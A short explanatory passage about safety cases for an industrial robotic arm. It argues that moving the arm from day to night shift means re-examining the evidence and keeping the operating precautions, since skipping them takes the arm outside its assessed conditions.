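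When engineers widen the domain, they have to go back to the description of the bench, look for new scenarios and argue each sub-claim again. An arm that has handed over 100,000 screwdrivers on the day shift has provided good evidence about that shift, but at night the light is different, the workers are more tired, and a cleaner may come through with a trolley. Much of the old evidence, such as the stopping times, will carry over, but the engineers need a reason for each piece they keep.

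The night shift might begin with the arm at its lowest speed, a technician present, and a lower threshold for stopping it. If the shift manager skips these precautions and leaves the arm switched on one evening, it will be working outside the conditions in its safety case, even though its software hasn't changed. Managers will be tempted to do this after a trouble-free summer.
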